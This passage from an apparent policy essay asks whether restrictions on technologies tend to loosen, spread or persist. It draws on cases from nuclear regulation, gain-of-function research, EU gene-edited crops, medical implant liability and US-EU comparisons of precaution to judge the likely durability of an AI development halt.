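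Bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted in dozens of countries since the late 1990s. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, California banned human cloning for five years, and in 2002 it made the ban permanent. There was little pressure to do otherwise, since few people want a cloned child and the technique remains dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The ban may simply be a sensible rule with no evidence against it so far, so its survival is only weak evidence of a ratchet.

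The American restriction on heritable gene editing is a better test. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose DNA has been changed in a way that later generations would inherit. The restriction is part of a yearly spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back a few weeks later. Despite the expiry date, the rule is easy to keep, because renewing it takes only a few lines in a huge spending bill and a member who objected might be accused of supporting designer babies.

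Demand for heritable gene editing is growing faster than demand for cloning ever did. Several start-ups have raised money to work on it, which will show whether the ban can survive once companies stand to gain from ending it. Britain already made an exception in 2015, when it legalized replacing an embryo's mitochondrial DNA, a small part of its total DNA, to prevent certain inherited diseases.

### Virus research: loosened, then tightened

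Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, usually to learn how a natural pandemic might begin. After two laboratories made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They resumed after a year.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on the viruses that cause flu, SARS and MERS. Many biologists objected that the pause also covered routine work, and the NIH exempted some projects. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals. Few projects went through that review, and critics thought it was far too weak.

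The Covid pandemic changed the politics of gain-of-function research, because many Americans, including senior officials, came to suspect that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Biden administration wrote a broader review policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued a stricter order. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing it.

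The government loosened the funding pause after three years and brought it back in a broader form about seven years later, even though scientists still disagreed about where Covid came from. Of the cases here, this one best fits Higgs's account of crises. It doesn't fit the single-dial view well, because Trump also ordered looser rules for nuclear reactors and supersonic flight within five weeks of restricting virus research.

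### The American nuclear reversal

Congress, the White House and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have been loosening American nuclear regulation since at least 2024, although nuclear power is the critics' main example of rules that tighten but never loosen. There were earlier attempts to loosen it. In 1989 the NRC created a single license to replace separate permits for building and operating a reactor, and a 2019 law required it to set schedules for its reviews. Utilities still ordered almost no reactors, because electricity demand was growing slowly and natural gas became cheap.

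The bigger change began with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. It passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 14 in the House, according to Harvard Law Review's *ADVANCE Act Strikes Right Balance for Nuclear Energy Regulation*. The law gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement. From then on the agency had to license reactors efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society, as Utility Dive reported. This was meant to correct the imbalance Crawford described, in which NRC staff got no credit for approving a plant. Harvard Law Review praised the act for lowering costs without deregulating and leaving the NRC independent.

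President Trump's *Executive Order 14300*, signed on May 23, 2025, accuses the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the downsides of doing so. It notes that only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation, compared with 133 authorized in the 24 years before. The order calls for quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and deciding on any new reactor within 18 months. It also tells the NRC to cut staff and rewrite essentially all of its regulations, with final versions due by late November 2026.

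The order requires the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has started. Such demands seem to have done the most damage in the 1970s. If the thresholds work, they could save builders far more than weaker radiation rules would.

The first rules that the NRC adopted under the order mostly change procedures:

- On October 22, 2026 it finalized a rule that lets companies support a license application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tried out. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reprints the agency's announcement, calls this the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still meet every safety requirement.
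- A week later it finalized new schedules for hearings in which opponents contest a license. These often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most within about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting them before its staff have completed their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
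- In November it announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and other significant safety questions, as reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Larger changes were proposed in July 2026. One is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026) writes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that it may be the most consequential such change in a generation. Another would remove ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable.

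The NRC proposed removing ALARA only five years after rejecting the same idea. In February 2015 it had received three petitions asking it to drop the linear model of radiation risk, remove ALARA, and double the yearly limit for workers to 10 rem, partly on the grounds that small doses are good for people. The agency rejected them six and a half years later. Its view of the science had hardly changed by the time it proposed removing ALARA, as Zhang (2026) points out in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. The main change was that a president had ordered the agency to reconsider.

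Under the proposal, the limit for workers would stay at 5 rem a year. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5, much as they do now. But they would no longer have to reduce doses below the limit wherever reasonable, as ALARA requires, and could refuse further measures by showing that these cost too much. The NRC would also let some workers exceed a yearly limit if their total over several years stayed within bounds. It considered just clarifying that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, but decided that this would not resolve the disputes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

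Whether this makes anyone less safe depends on what operators do. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits, because working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive. But under the NRC's own linear model, a worker who did receive 5 rem every year for twenty years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 6%. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes experts with differing views. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, wants the NRC to improve ALARA instead of abolishing it. Kathryn Higley, who leads an independent council on radiation protection, likes only parts of the proposal. She notes that workers who wear respirators to avoid a small dose may suffer heat stress that harms them more than the radiation would, but she thinks the United States may need the stricter international limit for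 workers if ALARA is abolished.

The proposal would also raise a standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year, calculated for a hypothetical person living at the plant's fence. Under the linear model, the extra 15 millirem would add a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 115,000 for each year spent there. The change is small, but it would loosen a numerical limit, which ratchet theories predict should be rare.

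### Did AI cause the nuclear reversal?

AI probably explains the urgency of the nuclear reversal better than its origins. Trump's order lists AI among the industries nuclear power could supply, and the NRC's July proposal mentions AI too. McDermott connects Trump's plan to quadruple nuclear output with surging demand from data centers. But the 2019 law came before the AI boom, and support for the ADVANCE Act owed much to concern about climate change and dependence on Russia, which supplies part of the enriched uranium for American reactors. Trump's order also cites geopolitical rivalry and a recent blackout in Spain and Portugal, among other reasons.

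If AI companies' demand for electricity is helping to loosen nuclear rules, a long AI halt would remove some of that pressure, and reactor rules might stay stricter than they otherwise would. A critic of a halt could fairly count that as harm to another technology, but it would result from lower demand for electricity and wouldn't require officials to become any more cautious.

The reversal took forty-five years, from the accident at Three Mile Island to the ADVANCE Act. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at forty years, so an AI halt that took as long to loosen would outlast most people alive today.

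The loosening may not last. A future president could withdraw Trump's order with a signature, and a serious accident at one of the new reactors could lead the government to restore the old rules. Critics also worry that an agency with fewer staff and orders to work faster will miss safety problems. No one has yet shown that the new rules make reactors cheaper. The changes so far show that a government can loosen rules that had tightened for decades, but not that it can undo the effects of those rules.

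### AI rules have already loosened

Governments have dropped or sought to delay several AI rules before those rules had much chance to become stricter. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Later that year the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

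American states have also delayed or weakened AI laws. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. New York's legislature passed a safety law for frontier AI in June 2025. The governor signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to weaken it, for example by cutting the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In each place, technology companies argued that the rules were costly or unworkable, and politicians worried about losing business to the United States, China or neighboring states.

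Other AI rules were added or kept. California adopted a safety law for frontier AI in September 2025, and the Commission's proposal largely preserved its powers over the makers of general-purpose models, which it gained in August 2026. In Europe, the delays mostly helped ordinary AI, while oversight of the most capable models went ahead. If caution about AI has to spread outward from frontier AI, these delays are mild evidence against that spread.

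Companies have also loosened their own rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. Bostrom's point about voluntary slowdowns would lead one to expect this. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait later that year, so a single company can both loosen and tighten its rules within months.

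All of these examples involve rules that were young, voluntary or not yet in force. Colorado's law had no inspectorate to enforce it, and no company had spent heavily on complying with it and wanted rivals to do the same. A halt that had lasted fifteen years would have both an inspectorate and such companies to defend it. The recent retreats show that AI companies can resist restrictions at the start, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could remove an established one. They may also make a long halt less likely to happen.

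### What the loosened cases have in common

| Restriction | How long it lasted | What happened | Who or what drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months | Guidelines replaced it, then became looser | Scientists; experiments on the feared harm |
| US control of airline fares and routes | 40 years | Congress abolished it | Economists, consumer groups, both parties |
| US ban on supersonic flight over land | 53 years by 2026 | FAA proposed a noise limit instead | Aircraft makers, the White House, quieter designs |
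| US nuclear regulation | About 45 years from Three Mile Island to the ADVANCE Act | Loosening under way | Congress, the White House, demand for power |
| German nuclear moratorium | 3 months | Became a complete phase-out | An established antinuclear movement |
| Human cloning bans | Since the late 1990s | Still in force | Little demand, serious medical danger |
| US restriction on heritable gene editing | Since 2015 | Renewed every year | Congress; fear of designer babies |
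| US gain-of-function funding pause | 3 years | Lifted in 2017, broader pause in 2025 | Biologists, then anger over Covid |

Where rules loosened, influential people wanted the restricted activity and had evidence that it was safer, or the rule more costly, than people had thought. Biologists cited experiments on mice, economists cited low air fares in California, and supporters of nuclear power cited decades of operation and cheaper reactors abroad. These advantages help but don't guarantee success. German utilities also wanted to keep their reactors and had a good safety record, but they failed to prevent the phase-out.

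Loosening also usually required action from outside the agency in charge. The NIH relaxed its own guidelines, but the FAA and the NRC loosened their rules under presidential orders, and Congress had to abolish the airline controls. Most of the institutions survived. The NRC still licenses reactors, and the NIH still publishes guidelines for recombinant DNA. These cases therefore support the claim that a halt would create lasting institutions more than the claim that its rules would only tighten.

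An AI halt would probably have many influential opponents, since almost every industry could profit from better AI, but they would have little evidence that loosening it was safe. If nobody may build a system above the limit, nobody can establish a safety record with one, and critics could point to a success abroad only if some other country had not joined the halt. A halt that allowed research on safety and on less capable models would be more like the recombinant DNA case, though results from weaker systems might not apply to stronger ones.

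The table can't give a reliable success rate, because people remember these cases for their dramatic events, and moratoriums that expire quietly are rarely written about. Suppose 80 of 100 moratoriums end on time and 20 become permanent. If historians write about one in twenty of those that ended and half of those that lasted, readers will know of 4 that ended and 10 that lasted. They will conclude that about 70% of moratoriums become permanent, when the true figure is 20%.

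The results also depend on when the count is made. In 2020, this table would have listed supersonic flight as a ban that had never ended and gain-of-function research as a pause that had. A sounder study would take every moratorium, including routine ones, that a group of legislatures passed in a set period and follow each for several decades.

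## Have restrictions on one technology spread to related ones?

A restriction on one technology can spread to another only if something links the two, such as the wording of a law, an agency that oversees both, a shared supplier or a name that frightens people.

### The relatives of nuclear fission

Fusion was the obvious technology for the rules on reactors to spread to. It releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas ordinary reactors split heavy ones. The NRC said in 2009 that it also had authority over commercial fusion, and a 2019 law included fusion machines among the "advanced reactors" for which the agency had to write rules.

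In January 2023, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the commissioners three options for regulating fusion. They could put it under the rules for fission plants, put it under the simpler rules for radioactive materials, or start with the simpler rules and later decide which designs to treat as reactors. That April the commissioners chose the simpler rules, which already cover devices from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators. Congress wrote this approach into law in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which classes fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator.

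The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed rule, cites physical differences to justify regulating fusion separately from fission. A fusion reaction stops by itself when something goes wrong, but operators may have to act to stop a fission one. Fission fuel also stays so hot after shutdown that it needs emergency cooling, which the NRC doesn't expect fusion machines to need. The proposal covers only designs with these features, in which a credible accident would give someone outside the site a low dose of radiation, for example less than 1 rem. If a company proposes something much more dangerous, the staff are supposed to go back to the commissioners. Fusion companies will still have to follow the radiation protection rules that apply to everyone the NRC licenses, so sharing a regulator with fission has brought fusion some of the same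 requirements, but not the reactor rules.

Public comments on the fusion rule closed in late May 2026, but the rule isn't final, and the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, doesn't expect the final version until 2027. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* points out that state governments will do most of the licensing. Some states have overseen laboratory fusion machines for more than 25 years, but nobody has run a commercial fusion plant yet, so there has been no accident at one to test whether the boundary holds.

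Food irradiation is a less clear case. Companies can kill bacteria and insects in food with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams, without making the food radioactive. In 1958 Congress passed a law on chemicals added to food, and defined "food additive" to include any source of radiation used to treat food. Somebody therefore has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that irradiation is safe for each kind of food, while freezing chicken needs no such approval. The FDA approved irradiation for poultry in 1990 and for red meat in 1997. American companies now irradiate a good deal of spice, but well under 1% of meat.

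The 1958 law restricted irradiation because legislators deliberately wrote it into a definition that brought it under the rules on chemical additives. Fear of nuclear power, which people often blame for this slow uptake, can't explain the law, because the first full-scale American nuclear power plant had opened only a few months earlier and the government was enthusiastically promoting irradiation. Fear better explains what happened after approval. The FDA requires a label saying the food was treated with radiation, and many food companies worried about protests. Shoppers may have minded less than the companies thought. When a grocer near Chicago sold labeled irradiated strawberries in 1992, they outsold the ordinary ones. Cost also mattered, since irradiation requires expensive equipment and refrigeration already works fairly well.

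Hospitals avoided the same problem with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) by changing its name. Chemists had called the underlying technique nuclear magnetic resonance since the 1940s, after the atomic nuclei that respond to the magnet. Doctors dropped "nuclear" in the early 1980s, as they began using the technique to scan patients. They probably did so partly because the word scared patients, but radiologists also wanted to keep the scanners separate from nuclear medicine, a rival specialty that injects patients with radioactive substances. MRI spread quickly under its new name, while chemists, who had no patients to reassure, kept the old one. Sellers of irradiated food could not make a similar change because the law required them to mention radiation. Stigma seems to have done more damage where the law required the frightening word.

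### The spaceship and the test ban

Project Orion was a plan for a spaceship powered by nuclear explosions. The crew would drop small bombs behind the ship one after another, and a heavy plate on shock absorbers would take the blasts and push the ship forward. The physicists Ted Taylor and Freeman Dyson worked on it at the company General Atomic from the late 1950s, until the US government stopped funding it in 1965.

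The 1963 test ban treaty made it illegal to fly Orion, a proposed spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions, and is usually said to have ended the project. It banned nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and also "any other nuclear explosion" there. Without those words, a government could have tested a bomb and called it something else. The ban was aimed at weapons, but this wording extended it to a spaceship with no military purpose.

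But Orion was already running out of sponsors. NASA had chosen chemical rockets to reach the Moon, and the Air Force struggled to show that it needed a giant spaceship. Dyson blamed the Defense Department, NASA and his fellow scientists, as well as the treaty's supporters, for the project's end. The treaty was enough to stop Orion, but the ship might well never have flown anyway. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns against the opposite mistake in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He argues that when governments abandon a technology because of its risks, people often assume afterwards that it could never have worked.

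The treaty's drafters also let countries keep setting off explosions underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 for civilian purposes, such as putting out burning gas wells, until 1988. The broad phrase that covered a spaceship didn't cover underground engineering because the treaty applied only to the places it named.

### Gene-edited crops in Europe

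European rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) are the clearest example of a legal definition restricting a newer technology. The EU's main law dates from 2001, when genetic modification usually meant inserting a gene from another species. The law covers any organism with genes altered in a way that doesn't happen naturally, but it exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders change a plant's own DNA without adding any.

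One nuclear-related technology, "atomic gardening," largely escaped both stigma and regulation. Since the 1950s, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and kept the useful mutants, producing thousands of crop varieties, including popular red grapefruits. AI Impacts mistakenly lists atomic gardening among the nuclear technologies that people proposed but never developed.

Gene editing lets breeders change DNA at a chosen spot, and the result can be identical to a natural mutation. It became much easier after 2012 with a tool called CRISPR. A French farmers' union and several other groups argued in court that the GMO rules should cover gene-edited plants. The biotech industry replied that gene editing was little different from natural mutation or the established radiation method, according to Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018). In January 2018 the EU court's legal adviser suggested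 that the exemption could apply.

In July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-528/16 Confédération paysanne and Others v Premier ministre* exempted from GMO rules only those mutagenesis techniques that breeders have conventionally used and that have a long safety record. The judges reasoned that newer techniques might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would conflict with the precautionary principle. A plant with many random mutations caused by radiation therefore stayed exempt, but a plant with one deliberate change needed full GMO authorization.

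Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, had been growing a gene-edited cabbage in his garden. EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that he told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," and wondered whether he had to remove it.

Scientists from more than 75 European research centers soon signed a statement calling for new rules. In a later survey by Euroseeds, the seed industry's trade association, roughly a third of large companies and two-fifths of smaller ones said they had stopped or reduced their work on the new techniques after the ruling. These companies wanted the law changed, so they had a reason to emphasize the damage. Still, their answers are plausible because authorization takes years and costs far more than a small breeder could earn from a minor crop.

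EU governments asked for a study of the problem in November 2019, and the European Commission proposed a law in July 2023. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it on June 17, 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to the EU's GMO rules in three decades.

According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the law puts edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant belongs in this category, it is exempt from the GMO rules, but its seed bags must still carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and an authorization, and member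 states may ban farmers from growing them.

A plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change. Those two traits made the original GM crops controversial. Farmers in Europe can already grow herbicide-tolerant crops bred by older methods, so concern about the traits has carried over only to gene editing. This part of the law looks more like a restriction spreading through stigma than the 2018 ruling does, though legislators also wanted to steer breeders towards traits such as drought resistance.

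According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on July 16, 2026, but the old rules cover gene-edited plants until it starts to apply on July 17, 2028. That start date is almost exactly ten years after the ruling. Two lawsuits could still disrupt the law. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, an article on the anti-GMO campaign site GMWatch, reports that Slovakia and a group of organic breeders have both challenged it in the EU's courts.

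The new boundary is also limited to plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2024) that the EU still has no separate route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. A cow with one small edit therefore remains under rules that legislators wrote mainly with transgenic crops in mind.

### From one drug to all drugs, and then to devices

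Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. The FDA had never approved it, because reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of its safety. When the American public learned in July 1962 how narrowly the country had avoided a disaster, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which President Kennedy signed that October.

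The main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked, using well-controlled studies. This had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices and misleading claims, and his bill was in serious trouble before the scandal. The scandal over one unsafe drug thus helped impose a test of effectiveness on every other drug, though mainly by winning votes for a requirement Kefauver already wanted.

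After the 1962 amendments, the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved since 1938 and found more than 1,000 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. The number had already begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too, so the amendments probably caused only part of the decline. Some of the drugs that companies didn't introduce would also have been ineffective.

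Restrictions then spread to medical devices. The FDA had little power to review devices before companies sold them, so at first, in the 1960s, it argued that some devices were legally drugs. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted this argument for the small paper discs that laboratories use to find out which antibiotic will kill a patient's bacteria, even though the discs never touch the patient.

Congress passed a separate law for medical devices in 1976. Drug regulation provided a model, but the immediate cause was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that had injured thousands of women. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk. Only the riskiest class had to meet a standard resembling the one for drugs, so a bandage maker, for example, did not have to run the kind of trial that a drug company does. Makers of many lower-risk devices could bring them to market by showing that they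 were similar to a device already on sale.

These classes have kept the effects of later rule changes fairly narrow. When the FDA moved some types of device into a less strict class, innovation in those types increased, but Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found no spillover to similar types. Congress separated dietary supplements from drugs even more firmly in 1994, when it let companies sell supplements without first proving to the FDA that they worked. Many supplements are pills that people take for their health, so a cautious regulator could easily have treated them as drugs. The supplement industry and its customers lobbied hard to prevent that.

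### How a failed jaw implant affected other implants

The best measurement of spread comes from lawsuits rather than regulation. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened to American medical implants after one kind failed.

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The FDA approved its implant in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but after several years the implants began to break apart and damage patients' bones. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant, because it still had money.

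Patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont received five cents for the material in each implant, so it would have had to supply 800 million implants to take in that much revenue. Silicone suppliers faced a similar wave of lawsuits over breast implants.

DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials for any permanent implant, not just jaw implants. Other large suppliers also left the market. About 60% of suppliers surveyed said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. They had little to lose, since implants brought in only about 0.005% as much polymer revenue as their other markets.

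Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose that the implant maker who values a batch of material most would pay 1 for it, and that the others' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each batch exposes the supplier to an expected legal cost of *l*, its most profitable price is

(1 + *l*) / 2,

and the share of implant makers who still buy is (1 − *l*) / 2. With no legal risk, half of them buy. At *l* = 0.5 only a quarter do, and once *l* reaches 1 no price makes the market worth serving. The supplier's profits from cars and textiles don't change, so it has no reason to do less research on polymers.

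To test this, Galasso and Luo collected 46,645 American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. The patent office sorts these into about 2,700 narrow categories. Galasso and Luo classed a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and compared the change in patenting in those categories after 1990 with the change in other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, so their result measures only the effect on products that were not at the center of the lawsuits.

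If implant categories had kept pace with the other devices, they would have averaged 1.54 patents a year. They averaged about 0.56 fewer, a 36% drop. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened afterwards as more suppliers withdrew.

To test whether patenting fell because patients had become afraid of implants in general or because implant makers worried about being sued themselves, Galasso and Luo also compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold in the same American market but could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by American companies fell significantly even relative to patenting by foreign ones, and the number of hospital procedures using implants didn't fall noticeably. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also declined, so companies were bringing fewer products to market as well as filing fewer patents. Polymer patents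 didn't decline significantly, even at DuPont, as the model predicts.

In August 1998 Congress protected suppliers of raw materials from most of these lawsuits if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting returned to its old level relative to other devices four or five years later. It didn't rise above that level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they call the calculation illustrative, and it doesn't fully count the injuries that patients may have avoided.

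Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which greater liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because companies invented safer products. The implant study doesn't show that strict liability usually reduces innovation, because the case was unusual. Large suppliers had almost nothing to gain from a small, risky market full of companies that might go bankrupt. Galasso and Luo think similar conditions could arise in AI and robotics, and they mention chips among the general-purpose inputs to which their argument might apply.

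When suppliers stay in the market, the effect seems to remain much closer to the original product. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against leading medical device companies. The sued companies and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the affected category, but the decline didn't spread to other kinds of device.

Legal doctrines already protected suppliers like DuPont, and its lawyers kept winning, but the risk of being sued still drove suppliers away. Verfassungsblog includes an even more extreme historical example. According to Maas, people in England didn't build mechanized sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. A restriction can affect businesses it doesn't legally cover if they are unsure what it covers.

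### Which connections mattered most

Restrictions spread most reliably through legal definitions, which brought food irradiation under the rules for additives, Orion under a weapons treaty, antibiotic discs under drug law and gene-edited crops under the GMO rules. Legislators had chosen broad words, often for good reasons, and officials or judges applied them to something new. This didn't require anyone to become more cautious in general. But in the gene-editing case, the European judges relied partly on the precautionary principle, so attitudes towards unfamiliar technology can affect how much a definition covers.

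The most clearly measured damage came through a shared supplier, although the people who started the lawsuits did not want to restrict pacemakers or artificial hips. Sharing an agency was less dangerous than might be expected, since the NRC oversees both fission and fusion but chose lighter rules for fusion. Stigma alone had a fairly weak effect, since MRI escaped it by changing its name.

Deliberate boundaries between technologies held best where lawmakers could point to a concrete difference and an organized group wanted the boundary. Fusion met both conditions, because the reaction stops by itself and 29 American companies were working on it by 2025. Setting the boundary before the industry had commercial plants also had very few drawbacks. Implant makers waited eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy for their protection, and European plant breeders will have waited ten years after the court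 ruling.

All of these technologies shared physics, materials, customers or a legal category with the one restricted first, so they are poor evidence about technology in general. A general increase in caution would be harder to trace, because it might leave no statute, ruling or supplier's letter.

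## Are societies cautious in general or only about particular risks?

A society that became more cautious in general would tighten its rules on many unrelated risks at about the same time, while one that judged each risk separately would tighten some rules and loosen or keep others. The most direct tests compare the United States with Europe, because many people believe one is more cautious in general than the other.

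### A hundred risks chosen at random

Most comparisons of American and European rules look at famous disputes, such as those over genetically modified food. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, thought this was likely to mislead, since a few prominent cases may not resemble the rest. They gathered every list of risks they could find in English-language research since 1970, merged the lists into 2,878 different risks, and drew 100 at random. The largest groups in the sample were workplace hazards (17 risks) and transport (13).

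Two researchers then independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a risk +1 for each year Europe was stricter, −1 for each year the United States was, and 0 for each year the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. They gave less weight to judgments they were unsure of.

The average score was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The United States was clearly stricter on alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. Europe looked somewhat stricter on toxic substances and transport, but chance could explain those differences. The individual risks followed many different paths:

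| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complicated | 12 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |

Of the 100 risks that Hammitt and colleagues compared, 21 moved towards stricter European rules after 1990 and 14 moved towards stricter American ones. If Europe had become more cautious in general, as many people think, nearly all of these 35 risks should have moved towards stricter European rules. A fair coin tossed 35 times gives a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 about 31% of the time. Hammitt and colleagues calculate that the overall shift was equivalent to only three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. They call the pattern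 "selective precautionary particularity".

This is good evidence against Europe having one general level of caution and the United States another. It is weaker evidence against the single-dial view, because the scores measure only which side was stricter. If both had become more cautious about everything at the same rate, every score would have stayed the same. The study also compares written rules, not their enforcement, and 12 of the 33 ties are risks for which the researchers found no specific rules. Few of the risks come from new inventions, and a country could regulate familiar risks such as ladders and swimming pools sensibly but still distrust anything unfamiliar.

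### Why David Vogel sees a general shift

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a different conclusion in his 2012 book *The Politics of Precaution*. In a summary for The Regulatory Review, he writes that American rules on health, safety and the environment were more likely to be stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that the reverse has been true since then. He gives three reasons for the change. Alarms about risks were more frequent and louder in Europe, European politicians of both left and right supported strict rules while Republicans in Congress turned against them, and American agencies increasingly had to justify new rules with formal risk assessments.

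Vogel's best evidence that caution can move from one field to another is in an earlier essay, *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2003). It describes how the British government insisted for years that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, then admitted in 1996 that ten people had developed a human form of the disease, probably from cattle. Over the next two years, the share of Britons strongly opposed to genetically modified food rose from 29% to 40%, though such food had nothing to do with mad cow disease. Hostile press coverage of genetic modification also increased after the scandal, so newspapers may have spread the fear from one food to the other.

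Similarly, French officials failed to protect hemophiliacs from blood contaminated with HIV, and more than 1,000 deaths were linked to their decisions. Three senior members of the government faced criminal charges. Vogel writes that French ministers later accepted almost every recommendation of the country's new food safety agency because they feared being accused again of endangering public health.

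In both countries caution spread between fields that shared no supplier or legal definition. But it started after lax regulation failed, not after a strict ban. Britons had learned not to believe officials who told them food was safe. An AI halt would not give people that reason to distrust officials, but an AI disaster after years of official reassurance might. Supporters of a halt could reasonably argue that preventing such a disaster would protect public trust in other technologies.

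Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, argue that Vogel found a general shift because of the cases he picked. Their own book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), combines the sample of 100 risks with a dozen case studies. Their book and Vogel's agree on nearly every case that both examine. Both find, for example, that Europe has been stricter since 1990 on genetically modified food, beef hormones and chemicals. But Wiener and colleagues also studied tobacco, fine particles in the air and terrorism, and found the United States stricter on all three. They say the United States was also stricter on mad cow disease. American authorities refused blood from anyone who had spent six months in Britain, which by Vogel's own account no European country did.

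Vogel replied that he was interested only in important risks to health and safety that businesses cause, which excludes terrorism and, in his view, donated blood. Wiener and colleagues therefore looked again at their random sample. Businesses at least partly caused about 80 of the 100 risks, and only five of those 80 had gone from stricter rules in America to stricter rules in Europe.

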